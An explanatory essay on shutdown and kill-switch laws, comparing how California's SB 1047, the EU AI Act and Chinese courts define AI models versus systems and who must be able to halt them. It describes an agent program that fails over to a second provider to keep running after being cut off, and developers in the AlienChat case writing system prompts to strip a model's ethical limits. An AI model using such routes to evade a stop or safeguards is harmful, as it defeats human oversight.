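# AI models or AI systems: what shutdown and kill-switch laws apply to

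## The parts of an AI deployment, and where a model ends and a system begins

Shutdown laws, or kill-switch laws, require someone to be able to halt an artificial intelligence (AI), or let a public authority order a halt. People drafting such a law must decide exactly what has to stop. The regulated unit is the thing to which the legal duty or order applies. It can be an AI model, which consists of the numbers produced by training and the design for computing with them, or an AI system, which also includes the interface and other parts that make the model usable. Some laws apply to a service or a company instead.

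Whether a law covers models or systems matters in practice because one model can run inside thousands of products, one product can use several models, and different companies often own the parts. Lawmakers have taken different approaches. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, applied to models and their derivatives. The EU AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models. A US export-control order of June 2026 concerned two named models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, takes another approach.

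### The parts of one assistant

Suppose a firm has an assistant that buys office supplies. An employee types that the printer paper has run out. The assistant checks the stock list, compares prices at a supplier, places an order and emails a confirmation.

The core of an AI deployment is its weights, the numbers fixed by training. They are stored in files, which anyone who has them can copy to other computers. The architecture specifies how to calculate with the weights. Together, the weights and architecture take text as input and produce more text as output, but they cannot buy anything on their own.

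The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as "buy only from these suppliers" or "ask a manager before spending more than $500", that the software places ahead of every request. Rewriting it takes minutes and doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further, for instance on the firm's past orders, and changes the numbers the model computes with. The firm can save the result as a complete new set of weights or as an adapter, a small file of extra trained numbers that attaches to the unchanged original weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to make an adapter.

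The scaffold is the program that turns the model's text into purchases. It sends the model the employee's request and a list of available tools. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, such as a catalogue search for A4 paper. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. The scaffold may also store notes between tasks.

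Filters screen what goes into the model or comes out of it. Some are lists of forbidden words, and others are small trained classifiers. Credentials are the passwords, access keys and card details that give access to other companies' services. The scaffold uses one key to call the model and another to log in at the supplier. A deployment also includes the computers it runs on. The model usually needs specialised chips in a data centre, while the scaffold can run on an ordinary server elsewhere.

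| Part | Who usually controls it | What halting or removing it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the developer's servers | The model's developer | Every product that calls this model there |
| A downloaded copy of the weights | Whoever holds the copy | That copy only |
| System prompt | The firm using the assistant | The behaviour it calls for; the model and scaffold keep running |
| Adapter | Whoever did the fine-tuning | The trained-in change; the original model still works |
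| Scaffold | The firm, or its software supplier | This assistant's actions; other users of the model notice nothing |
| Filters | The model's host, sometimes the firm | Nothing, since removal only takes away a check; a stricter filter can block some requests |
| Credentials | The company that issued them | Access to one service, such as ordering from the supplier |
| Computers | A cloud company and its tenant | Whatever runs on them, until someone restarts it elsewhere |

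Halting any of these leaves past actions in place. If the order for paper has reached the supplier, someone has to cancel it separately.

### Three test deployments

Three versions of the assistant are the test cases for every law discussed in later sections. They do the same job, and an employee might not be able to tell them apart.

In the prompted deployment, the firm writes instructions for a model hosted by the model's developer. The developer keeps the weights, the filters and the computers, and its service supplies whatever tools the assistant needs. The firm has only its prompt and its account with the developer. The firm can stop the assistant by closing that account, and the developer can stop it by refusing the firm's requests.

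In the fine-tuned deployment, the firm downloads an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. The original training took 2×10^26 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and training computation is usually measured by the total.) The firm fine-tunes the weights with 10^21 FLOP, 1/200,000 of the original computation, and runs the result on rented servers. Both the firm and the company that rents out the servers can stop it. The original developer has no technical way to reach the copy.

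In the scaffolded deployment, the firm writes its own agent program, which calls a hosted model and switches to another company's model if the first one fails. If the first developer cuts the firm off, the program registers an error and sends the same request to the second company, and the order for paper still goes through. This can happen without either developer knowing that the other is involved. To stop the agent reliably, someone has to shut down the program itself, cut off access to both models at once, or revoke the credentials used for ordering.

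### Why the boundary is in dispute

Engineers largely agree on what these parts are, but disagree about which of them the word "model" covers. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for an answer in the existing literature in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met their criteria, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of the model definitions described a model only by its place in a system. The collection leans towards Europe and the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) because the database search covered only English-language work.

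Most of the official definitions go back to the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose expert group adapted its vocabulary from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Sun and colleagues traced how the OECD's use of "model" then shifted. In 2019 a model was an "actionable representation" of the environment outside the system, and a separate item, the "operational logic", turned inputs into outputs. For the office assistant, the model in this sense would be something like a picture of stock levels and prices, and the operational logic would be whatever picks the order.

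In 2022 the OECD replaced "operational logic" with "AI model" in its diagram, merging the two concepts. The text still described a model as a representation, but added that it "interacts with" its environment. Sun and colleagues object that models do not interact with anything. A game-playing model gives a probability for each possible move, and the software around it makes the move. A 2024 memorandum went further and described the model as a core component that makes inferences from inputs to produce outputs. It also described models as representations, as input-output functions and as simulations of how the environment will change. The OECD widened the term because some AI methods involve no representation of the environment, so under the 2019 wording they had no model. But a model that covers everything from input to output is hard to distinguish from the system that contains it.

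This does little harm as a description, since the OECD's texts are not binding and the 2024 memorandum deliberately does not cover liability. It causes difficulty when legislators use the same words to assign duties. The OECD now defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and the EU AI Act's definition follows this closely. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* points out that the Act has no general definition of "AI model". The Act defines only general-purpose AI models.

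### The line that Sun and colleagues propose

For present-day AI built on neural networks, Sun and colleagues define a model as an architecture and its trained parameters (weights and similar numbers). They define a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

They count a part as belonging to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They also include the architecture, which does not consist of trained parameters, because parameters produce nothing without a specification of how to compute with them.

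The weights are part of the model, and so is a LoRA adapter, which adjusts the model's parameters and has no use on its own. A system prompt is not part of the model, however much it changes the output, because it is text. Retrieval, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, is also outside the model, and the database behind it is at most a component of the system. The temperature setting, which controls the randomness of the output, is outside the model too. An agent program with its memory, planning and tools, together with the model it calls, is a system.

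Filters are harder to classify. Some are word lists with no trained parameters, and others are trained classifiers. Sun and colleagues count filters as part of a model "in some cases". They also hold that trained parts form a single model when they work together on one inference and cannot perform it separately. A classifier that screens finished text can work alone, so by that rule it looks like a second model inside the same system. But in discussing EU law, they treat output filters as system components.

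Under this scheme, the prompted deployment is a new system around an unchanged model. The fine-tuned deployment contains a changed model. The scaffolded deployment is one system with two unchanged models.

This line is attractive because an inspector can check it by looking at files, but it is a poor guide to behaviour, since a few sentences of prompt can change what an assistant does more than a round of fine-tuning does. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) would instead decide whether a modified model is a new one by measuring how much its behaviour has changed. Hacker and Holweg (2025) sort modifications into insubstantial ones, which include system prompts, and substantial ones, which include jailbreaking (getting a model past its built-in restrictions). A system prompt written as a jailbreak would seem to belong in both groups. Sun and colleagues reply that both proposals measure changes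 to a model without first specifying what the model is. That criticism is fair, although their own definition leaves open how large a change makes a new model.

Companies often blur the distinction between models and systems too, by selling weights, filters and a system prompt as one package and calling it a model. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also covers safety filtering in the product. Sun and colleagues argue that a company selling a bundle that contains a model still has a model provider's duties. They recommend that providers state in their documentation what they count as part of the model.

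They also list cases that they cannot settle:

- whether the tools an agent can use belong to the system, which for the office assistant might mean the supplier's website
- whether the documents that a retrieval tool searches are inside the system or outside it
- when a modified model becomes a new one. European Commission guidance uses a third of the original training effort as a marker, but light fine-tuning can strip out safety behaviour while much heavier training changes little
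- whether altering the architecture's calculations, with every weight left alone, yields a different model

Sun and colleagues concede that the boundary between model and system matters only where it matches a real division of control between different actors, and that regulators should revise or abandon it once it no longer does. This may be the paper's most useful point for shutdown laws.

### AlienChat: who answered for a prompt

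A criminal case in Shanghai depended on such a division. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app, connected it to foreign language models in May 2023 without the required security assessment or registration. They wrote system prompts with phrases such as "explicit sexual content is allowed". By April 2024, when police arrested them and the service stopped, the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying. Police experts sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene.

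The defence blamed the model. One developer's lawyer told the South China Morning Post that the foreign models of the time were prone to producing pornographic text, and that "we didn't develop the base model" (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026). He also asked for experiments to show whether the same prompts would necessarily lead to such text. This was a sensible request, because the prompts explain less if the models produced such text without them.

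The Xuhui District People's Court attributed the obscene output to the system prompts that the developers had written and modified to get past the model's ethical limits. It also held that the app's output was highly controllable and predictable and that the developers had substantive control over it, according to the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月* (2026). In September 2025 the court convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

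On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating such materials but left the sentences unchanged, 刘 (2026) reported in the Beijing News article *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. The authorities had disagreed from the start about which verb applied. The prosecution had charged only dissemination, which treats the developers as people who passed the material on. Adding production treats them as its makers, even though a model built by someone else generated all the text.

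Sun and colleagues say that their definitions lead to the same result, since the developers changed the system's behaviour through parts outside the model. The definitions do show where the change was made, but the blame followed from the court's finding about control, which a court could reach without any theory of where models end. The line between model and system would have decided the case if the offence had applied only to people who build or modify a model. The two developers would then have had a good defence, because a prompt doesn't modify any parameters.

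The case also shows the limits of the remedy. The foreign models behind AlienChat kept running after the service shut down, and another developer with access to them could have written the same prompt.

Chinese courts and officials have since followed the same reasoning. A court in Yuyao convicted six people over a chatbot and image generator. According to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users acted only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. The judge said they had "trained" the model into a criminal tool, although the reported methods were rewritten system prompts, role cards and an added image function, none of which an engineer would call training.

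On 6 December 2026, the cybersecurity bureau of China's public security ministry took a similar view of companies in general. A firm that calls another company's model and offers the result to the public is itself the service provider, according to 联合早报's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. The firm must complete its own registration and safety assessment, even if the model's developer has already filed.

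### Stop capability and stop order

Shutdown laws can impose a duty to maintain a stop capability, create a power to issue stop orders, or do both. The duty requires someone to build the technical means of halting an AI, and to keep it working, before anything has gone wrong. The power lets an authority order someone to halt, restrict or withdraw an AI. If a law contains only the duty, whoever controls the stop mechanism decides whether to use it, while a law with only the power may lead to orders that a company has no means of obeying.

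A capability duty raises engineering questions, such as whether the switch covers orders already under way, who may use it, and what happens if the agent program restarts automatically after a crash. The main difficulty with a stop order is deciding which company receives it, which product it covers, and in which countries it applies.

Italy's data protection authority issued an order of this kind in 2023, when it temporarily restricted ChatGPT. It objected in part that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting the personal data used in training. The order applied to the service in Italy, as Sun and colleagues note, but the data had already shaped the model's parameters. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and user rights. The company did not say publicly whether it had removed any personal data used in earlier training.

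An order can also be much narrower than a shutdown. *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026), by the law firm Chang Tsi & Partners, summarises guidance that China's Supreme People's Court issued in September 2026. Chinese civil law obliges online services to take "necessary measures" against unlawful content, which has usually meant deleting it. A generative service has no fixed item to delete. Under the guidance, it instead stops generating the material and blocks the prompts that produce it, while the rest of the service can keep running.

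The test deployments show that a stop capability and a shutdown order don't always stop the system. In the prompted deployment, the developer has a working stop capability and can obey an order within minutes. In the fine-tuned deployment, an order to the original developer would at most take down the download page, and the firm would keep running its copy on rented servers. In the scaffolded deployment, even if the first developer had a perfect switch and used it as soon as the order arrived, the agent program would send its next request to the second company.

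## California's SB 1047: the model and its derivatives

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models, among other things, to have a shutdown method in place before training a model. The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1. Both houses passed the final version in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

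The bill was written to regulate models. Because people copy models, retrain them and build software around them, the drafters also added "derivatives". The main difficulty is working out which derivatives a shutdown had to cover.

### What the final text covered

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version sent to the governor, would have applied to "covered models". Until the end of 2026, a covered model would have been one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, a state body, could have changed the number of operations, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

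The bill defined "model weight" but not "artificial intelligence model". The draft that the California Legislature printed on 16 April did define a model, as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. That is close to the OECD's description of an AI system. In June the drafters used the same description to define "artificial intelligence" instead, as the marked-up text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows.

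A "covered model derivative" was any of these:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning"
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy "combined with other software"

SB 1047 defined post-training modification as changing a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning it, giving it access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and building it into other software. Sun and colleagues would count the tools and surrounding software as part of the system, not the model. The bill instead treated a model combined with other software as a kind of model derivative, so although it was written about models, it also covered some systems.

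"Full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model "controlled by a developer", and the operation of all derivatives "controlled by a developer". A developer was anyone who did the initial training of a covered model, or who fine-tuned one heavily enough to create a new covered model, using at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

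SB 1047 required the developer to maintain the ability to shut everything down "promptly", a word the bill left undefined, and to take into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The developer also had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in a safety protocol, which it had to publish with redactions. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a walkthrough from the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill, notes that developers could choose their own shutdown method.

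No official could order a shutdown directly, although the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. Developers could be fined for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. A developer that never built the switch would therefore have risked an injunction, but probably not a fine until this caused harm or an imminent threat.

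### The three test deployments under the bill

Suppose that every hosted model in the office-assistant examples is large and expensive enough to be a covered model.

In the prompted deployment, the weights run on the developer's servers, so the developer controls them and must be able to stop them. Whether the firm's system prompt counts as a post-training modification doesn't matter, because stopping the model also stops the assistant and every other product that uses the model. The bill required the developer to be able to stop everything it controlled, but didn't require a separate switch for each customer.

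In the scaffolded deployment, the developer holds the weights and the firm holds the agent program. On one reading, the program and the model only exchange messages, so nobody has combined a copy of the model with anything. On another, the working agent is a copy "combined with other software", and so a derivative. The developer would then control only part of the derivative, and the bill had no rule for split control.

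In practice the result is the same. The developer would have had to be able to shut down the weights, because they are a covered model under its control. Once it did, the firm's program would switch to the second company's model. The second developer would also have needed a shutdown switch, but the bill did not require the two developers to act together. The firm would have had no duty to be able to stop its own program because, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill imposed obligations only on developers and on operators of large computing clusters, apart from a rule against contractors retaliating against whistleblowers.

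The software clause would have mattered more if the developer had sold the whole purchasing agent as its own product. The agent would then have been a derivative under the developer's control, so a full shutdown would have had to include it. But the text left open whether the developer could just stop running the model or also had to stop purchases that the program had already queued.

The fine-tuned deployment falls outside the shutdown duty because the original developer doesn't control the firm's copy. The sponsors' walkthrough states that a developer who releases a model's weights has no duty to be able to shut down the copies that other people use. The firm isn't a developer either, because its 10^21 operations of fine-tuning are 1/30,000 of the threshold for a new covered model.

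The bill still placed other duties on open-weight developers. Before releasing a model, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm. These rules applied to derivatives whether or not the developer would control them. For open weights, the bill therefore relied on the decision to release, the last point at which the developer can stop every copy.

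### How "controlled by a developer" entered the bill

The early drafts went further and required "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch'", in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March draft. The April text defined full shutdown as stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer or storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". It didn't specify which person, so a broad reading included anyone who had downloaded the model.

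Developers could avoid the duty by certifying that their model qualified for a "limited duty exemption" because it would have no hazardous capability. They could make this assessment before training, when there was no model to test. The Assembly committee later removed the exemption.

*California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, reports that supporters of open models feared only closed models could comply, because developers can't access downloaded copies. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. It wanted the user who intended harm to be liable instead.

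Wiener's amendments of 5 June narrowed the definition to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. They also added an exception for models obtained under a licence that was "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. This appears to describe an ordinary open licence, which anyone can accept by downloading the model. The Chamber called the exception hard to interpret and insufficient. The criticism was reasonable, because the exception depended on how someone had obtained a licence, while the practical problem was who could reach the copy.

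Later that month the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the licence exception and limited shutdown to derivatives "controlled by a developer". It explained that the new wording would let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than the model itself. The committee told open-source developers that the models they download would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

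The committee's draft defined full shutdown as stopping "any" of three things: training, a covered model, or all derivatives under the developer's control. A developer that could halt only its training runs might therefore have argued that it complied. By 22 August the California Legislature had changed "any" to "all" and narrowed the second item to covered models that the developer controls. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, presented that month's changes as a response to concerns from industry, academics and the open-source community.

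Limiting the shutdown duty to what the developer controlled made the duty possible to meet. It also meant that releasing a model's weights reduced what the developer had to be able to shut down.

### A copy on a cloud company's servers

The bill did not define "controlled". A developer that runs its model in its own data centre plainly controls it. A developer that rents servers probably does too, since it can log in, stop the program and delete the files.

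Control is harder to determine when a cloud company holds a copy under licence and sells it as part of its own service. The cloud company's engineers run the copy, while the developer may have a contractual right to withdraw it or may only receive a share of the revenue. The 5 June wording would have settled the matter because it covered copies held by cluster operators.

A court could have treated a developer's right to have the copy switched off at short notice as control. The final bill required courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours that reading. But the drafters had removed "custody" and "possession" along with the reference to cluster operators, so a court might have concluded that they meant something narrower. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described the duty as applying to models that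 companies "directly control". That would exclude most partner copies, but the word "directly" is not in the bill's definition. Most likely, a copy the developer could promptly withdraw would have counted as under its control, and one it had licensed outright would not.

The definition refers to models controlled by "a developer", not by the developer that trained them. Some cloud companies also train very large models, which would make them developers too. Read literally, the definition could also cover a copy of someone else's model on such a company's servers, and the cloud company would need to be able to stop it. Nothing in the committee analyses or the sponsors' walkthrough suggests that anyone intended this.

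Cloud companies had their own shutdown duty. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the cluster had to be able to shut down any resources used "to train or operate models under the customer's control". The June draft had covered only resources used for training. The maximum fine was $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations.

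This duty would have provided a second way to shut a model down when its developer ran it on rented servers. It would also have covered a very large customer running open weights, even though the original developer had no power over that copy. It would not have covered the office-assistant firm, whose few rented servers have far too little computing power. The bill defined a computing cluster as one that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second, and even a cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26. The duty also does not clearly fit a cloud company that sells a partner's model as its own service, because the customers buying access do not control the model.

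### The fine-tuning clause

Read literally, the fine-tuning clause covered a copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This seems to leave cheaper fine-tunes uncovered, even those on the developer's own servers. That is odd, because the clause would cover a heavily changed model but not a barely changed one.

Converting the thresholds into dollars shows how much the clause would leave out. The bill relied on market prices but didn't specify any, so the figures here assume that a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, $2 pays for 1.44×10^18 operations.

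| Training or fine-tuning | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Result on a literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's fine-tune | 10^21 | about 700 | about $1,400 | Outside the fine-tuning clause |
| Fine-tune costing $10 million | 7.2×10^24 | 5 million | $10 million | The clause begins just above this |
| Upper limit of the clause | 3×10^25 | 20.8 million | $41.7 million | From here, a new covered model |
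| Minimum for a new model | 10^26 | 69.4 million | $139 million | Anything larger is a covered model |
| The open-weight model that the firm downloaded | 2×10^26 | 139 million | $278 million | Covered model |

At this price, the clause covers only fine-tunes that cost between $10 million and about $42 million. The range narrows as computing gets cheaper. Below 48 cents a chip-hour, even 3×10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million, so the clause would cover nothing.

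The gap matters when a developer customises models for its clients. Suppose a client uploads past orders, and the developer trains and hosts a version for $1,400. The developer controls that version, but on the literal reading, the fine-tuning clause would let it leave thousands of such versions running during a "full" shutdown. The gap doesn't affect the fine-tuned test deployment, because the original developer doesn't control the firm's copy.

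The drafting history suggests that this was a mistake. In June the clause covered every copy fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 operations, with no minimum cost, and a copy fine-tuned with more than that counted as a new covered model. Every fine-tuned copy therefore fell into one of the two categories.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the clause as covering even lightly fine-tuned models. It worried that the original developer would remain responsible for a model even after someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing as the original training. It also pointed out that far less fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to begin doing so, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. That is about one part in 65 million of the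 13 trillion tokens used to train GPT-4, according to leaked figures that the committee thought roughly right. It would make little sense for the committee to worry about such fine-tunes if the definition left them out.

By 22 August, the bill included the $10 million condition in its definitions of both a new covered model and a derivative. The sponsors' walkthrough explains the first use by saying that someone who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of computing "is not a developer and has no obligations under the bill". The condition in the definition of a new covered model was enough to protect small companies, so repeating it for derivatives protected nobody new and created the gap. The walkthrough describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

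The bill could also be read to cover the cheap fine-tunes, because "the cost of which" can grammatically refer to the limit of 3×10^25 operations instead of the amount the developer actually used. The clause would then include everything below the limit. But the same words in the definition of a new covered model set a real condition on cost, at least as the sponsors understood them, and courts usually give repeated words the same meaning.

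The software clause could also cover fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned copy is still a copy, and a hosted model needs software to feed it requests and return its output, so almost any hosted fine-tune is "combined with other software". But if all hosted fine-tunes qualify this way, the limits in the fine-tuning clause have almost no purpose, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. The same objection applies to the argument that a fine-tuned model is itself a covered model because its weights still result from more than 10^26 operations of training.

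Adding an adapter may not have counted as fine-tuning under the bill, which defined fine-tuning as "adjusting the model weights" with additional data. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. Adding one could instead be another kind of post-training modification, which had no minimum cost. It would then create a derivative, while an equally cheap fine-tune of the full weights would not. Engineers call both fine-tuning, and it is hard to think of a reason to treat them differently.

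A court would probably have read the bill to cover cheap fine-tunes that the developer hosted. The June draft, the sponsors' explanation and the instruction to construe the bill liberally support that reading. But a developer could have relied on the plain wording to argue otherwise. The drafters could have avoided the problem by deleting the $10 million condition from the definition of derivatives.

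Because the final threshold was fixed, responsibility would have passed to a new developer after proportionally less fine-tuning as models grew, unless the state agency raised the threshold from 2027 onward. The 5 June draft had ended the original developer's responsibility once someone fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of the computing used to train it, which would be 5×10^25 operations for the firm's open-weight model. The final threshold of 3×10^25 operations is 15% of the computing used to train that model, and would be 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

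### The veto and SB 53

Newsom objected to what the bill regulated. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that focusing on the most expensive and largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether an AI system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He complained that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (Fortune, 2024).

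The law firm Pillsbury saw the bill as part of a wider debate over whether AI laws should regulate models and their developers or the applications and uses of AI. Lawmakers could address Newsom's objection about smaller models by lowering the threshold number of operations while still regulating models. Addressing his objection about high-risk uses would mean regulating deployed systems instead of models.

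A shutdown law limited to high-risk uses would probably leave out all three office assistants, because buying printer paper is not a high-risk use. Yet the hosted model behind the first assistant may also serve thousands of other products, and its developer can stop them all at once. A law that regulates only deployments makes no use of that ability unless it also places a duty on whoever hosts the model. Newsom's argument about false security was stronger. The bill's title and its phrase "full shutdown" suggested more than the final text required, since downloaded copies and customers' agent programs could keep running.

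In 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed shutdown capabilities among SB 1047's requirements in its July analysis of SB 53, but SB 53 has no full-shutdown requirement. A developer may describe a shutdown procedure in the safety framework it must publish, though California law does not require it to build a shutdown switch.

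## The EU AI Act's stop requirement for high-risk AI systems

Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored what people use an AI for. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bases its stop requirement on intended use. It requires a stop button or equivalent on AI systems that their suppliers intend for certain high-risk purposes, such as choosing whom to hire. A system for buying office supplies doesn't need one, even if it runs on the same model as a hiring system.

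No company has to comply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What counts as a system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system, in nearly the same words as the OECD, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A model alone doesn't qualify because it needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Commission cites Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, for this distinction.

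All three office assistants are therefore AI systems. The open-weight model that the firm downloads for the fine-tuned deployment becomes part of an AI system only when the firm connects it to software that sends it requests.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". For now, an agent needs a stop button only if it qualifies as high-risk under the same test as any other AI system.

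### What the stop has to do

The provider of a high-risk system must design the stop. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people overseeing the system must be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and the system must then halt in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an individual output, so they can reject one bad decision without stopping the system.

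The provider must meet the stop requirement "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build the measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify a measure for the deployer to put in place. A hosted recruitment tool might have an on-screen stop button, while software installed on a customer's own servers might come with instructions for halting it.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state, and cutting the power often won't produce one. If someone halts a purchasing agent after it places an order but before it records it, the agent may place the same order again when it restarts. A recruitment system halted halfway through might leave half the applicants without scores, and a later program might treat a missing score as a rejection. A safe stop would also hold back the rejection emails.

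Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the requirement is rarely detailed enough to settle who may stop a system, when they may do so, what a safe state is, what happens if the system evades the stop, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The Act partly answers the first two questions by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use when they see certain risks. But Perez is right about safe states and evasion, which matter most for agents.

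Article 14 also requires a way to halt only the high-risk system, so the model behind it can keep running for everyone else. SB 1047 would have required a developer to be able to shut down every covered model and derivative it controlled.

### Who must act, and when

Article 14 creates a stop capability. Other articles determine when someone has to use it and when an authority can issue a stop order.

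| Article | Who acts | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Before supplying a high-risk system | Design it so that overseers can halt it safely |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
| 20 | Provider | Reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
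| 79 | National authority | Sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk | Evaluate it and, if it breaches the Act, order correction, withdrawal or recall |
| 80 | National authority | Sufficient reason to think that a provider wrongly exempted its system from the high-risk class | Reassess the system and order compliance |
| 81 | European Commission | A dispute over a national measure | Decide whether the measure is justified |
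| 82 | National authority | A high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | Order the operator to remove the risk |

Withdrawal prevents further supply of a system. Recall also affects customers who already have it, by taking it out of service or disabling it.

In the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer's duty to suspend use covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. A recruiter who ignores the instructions and causes harm breaks a separate rule requiring deployers to follow them, but the wording doesn't expressly require that recruiter to stop using the system.

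An official order can be slow because the European Commission's text of *Article 79* requires an authority to evaluate the system first. If the authority finds a breach, it gives the operator a deadline to act of at most 15 working days, or less if other EU product law requires it. The authority can choose a much shorter one, but the article sets no emergency deadline of hours or minutes. If the operator doesn't act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other countries' authorities and the Commission then have three months to object.

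*Article 82*, in the European Commission's text, gives authorities broader power because they don't have to find a breach. They can act against a system that has passed every test but still turns out to be dangerous. The article applies only to high-risk systems.

Which authority supervises an AI system also depends on who developed its parts. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's AI Office supervises a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with some exceptions. A firm that builds a system on another company's model normally answers to its national authority. Orders against the hosted assistant and against a customer's agent program could therefore come from different offices.

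### Why buying paper needs no stop button

A system can become high-risk in two ways. One is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that must undergo an outside safety assessment before sale. The other is for its provider to intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure.

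The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) describes intended purpose as "the only relevant determinant" for the listed uses. The purpose comes from the provider's instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change it. The model's size, the customisation method and the system's tools matter only if they change what the provider intends the system to do.

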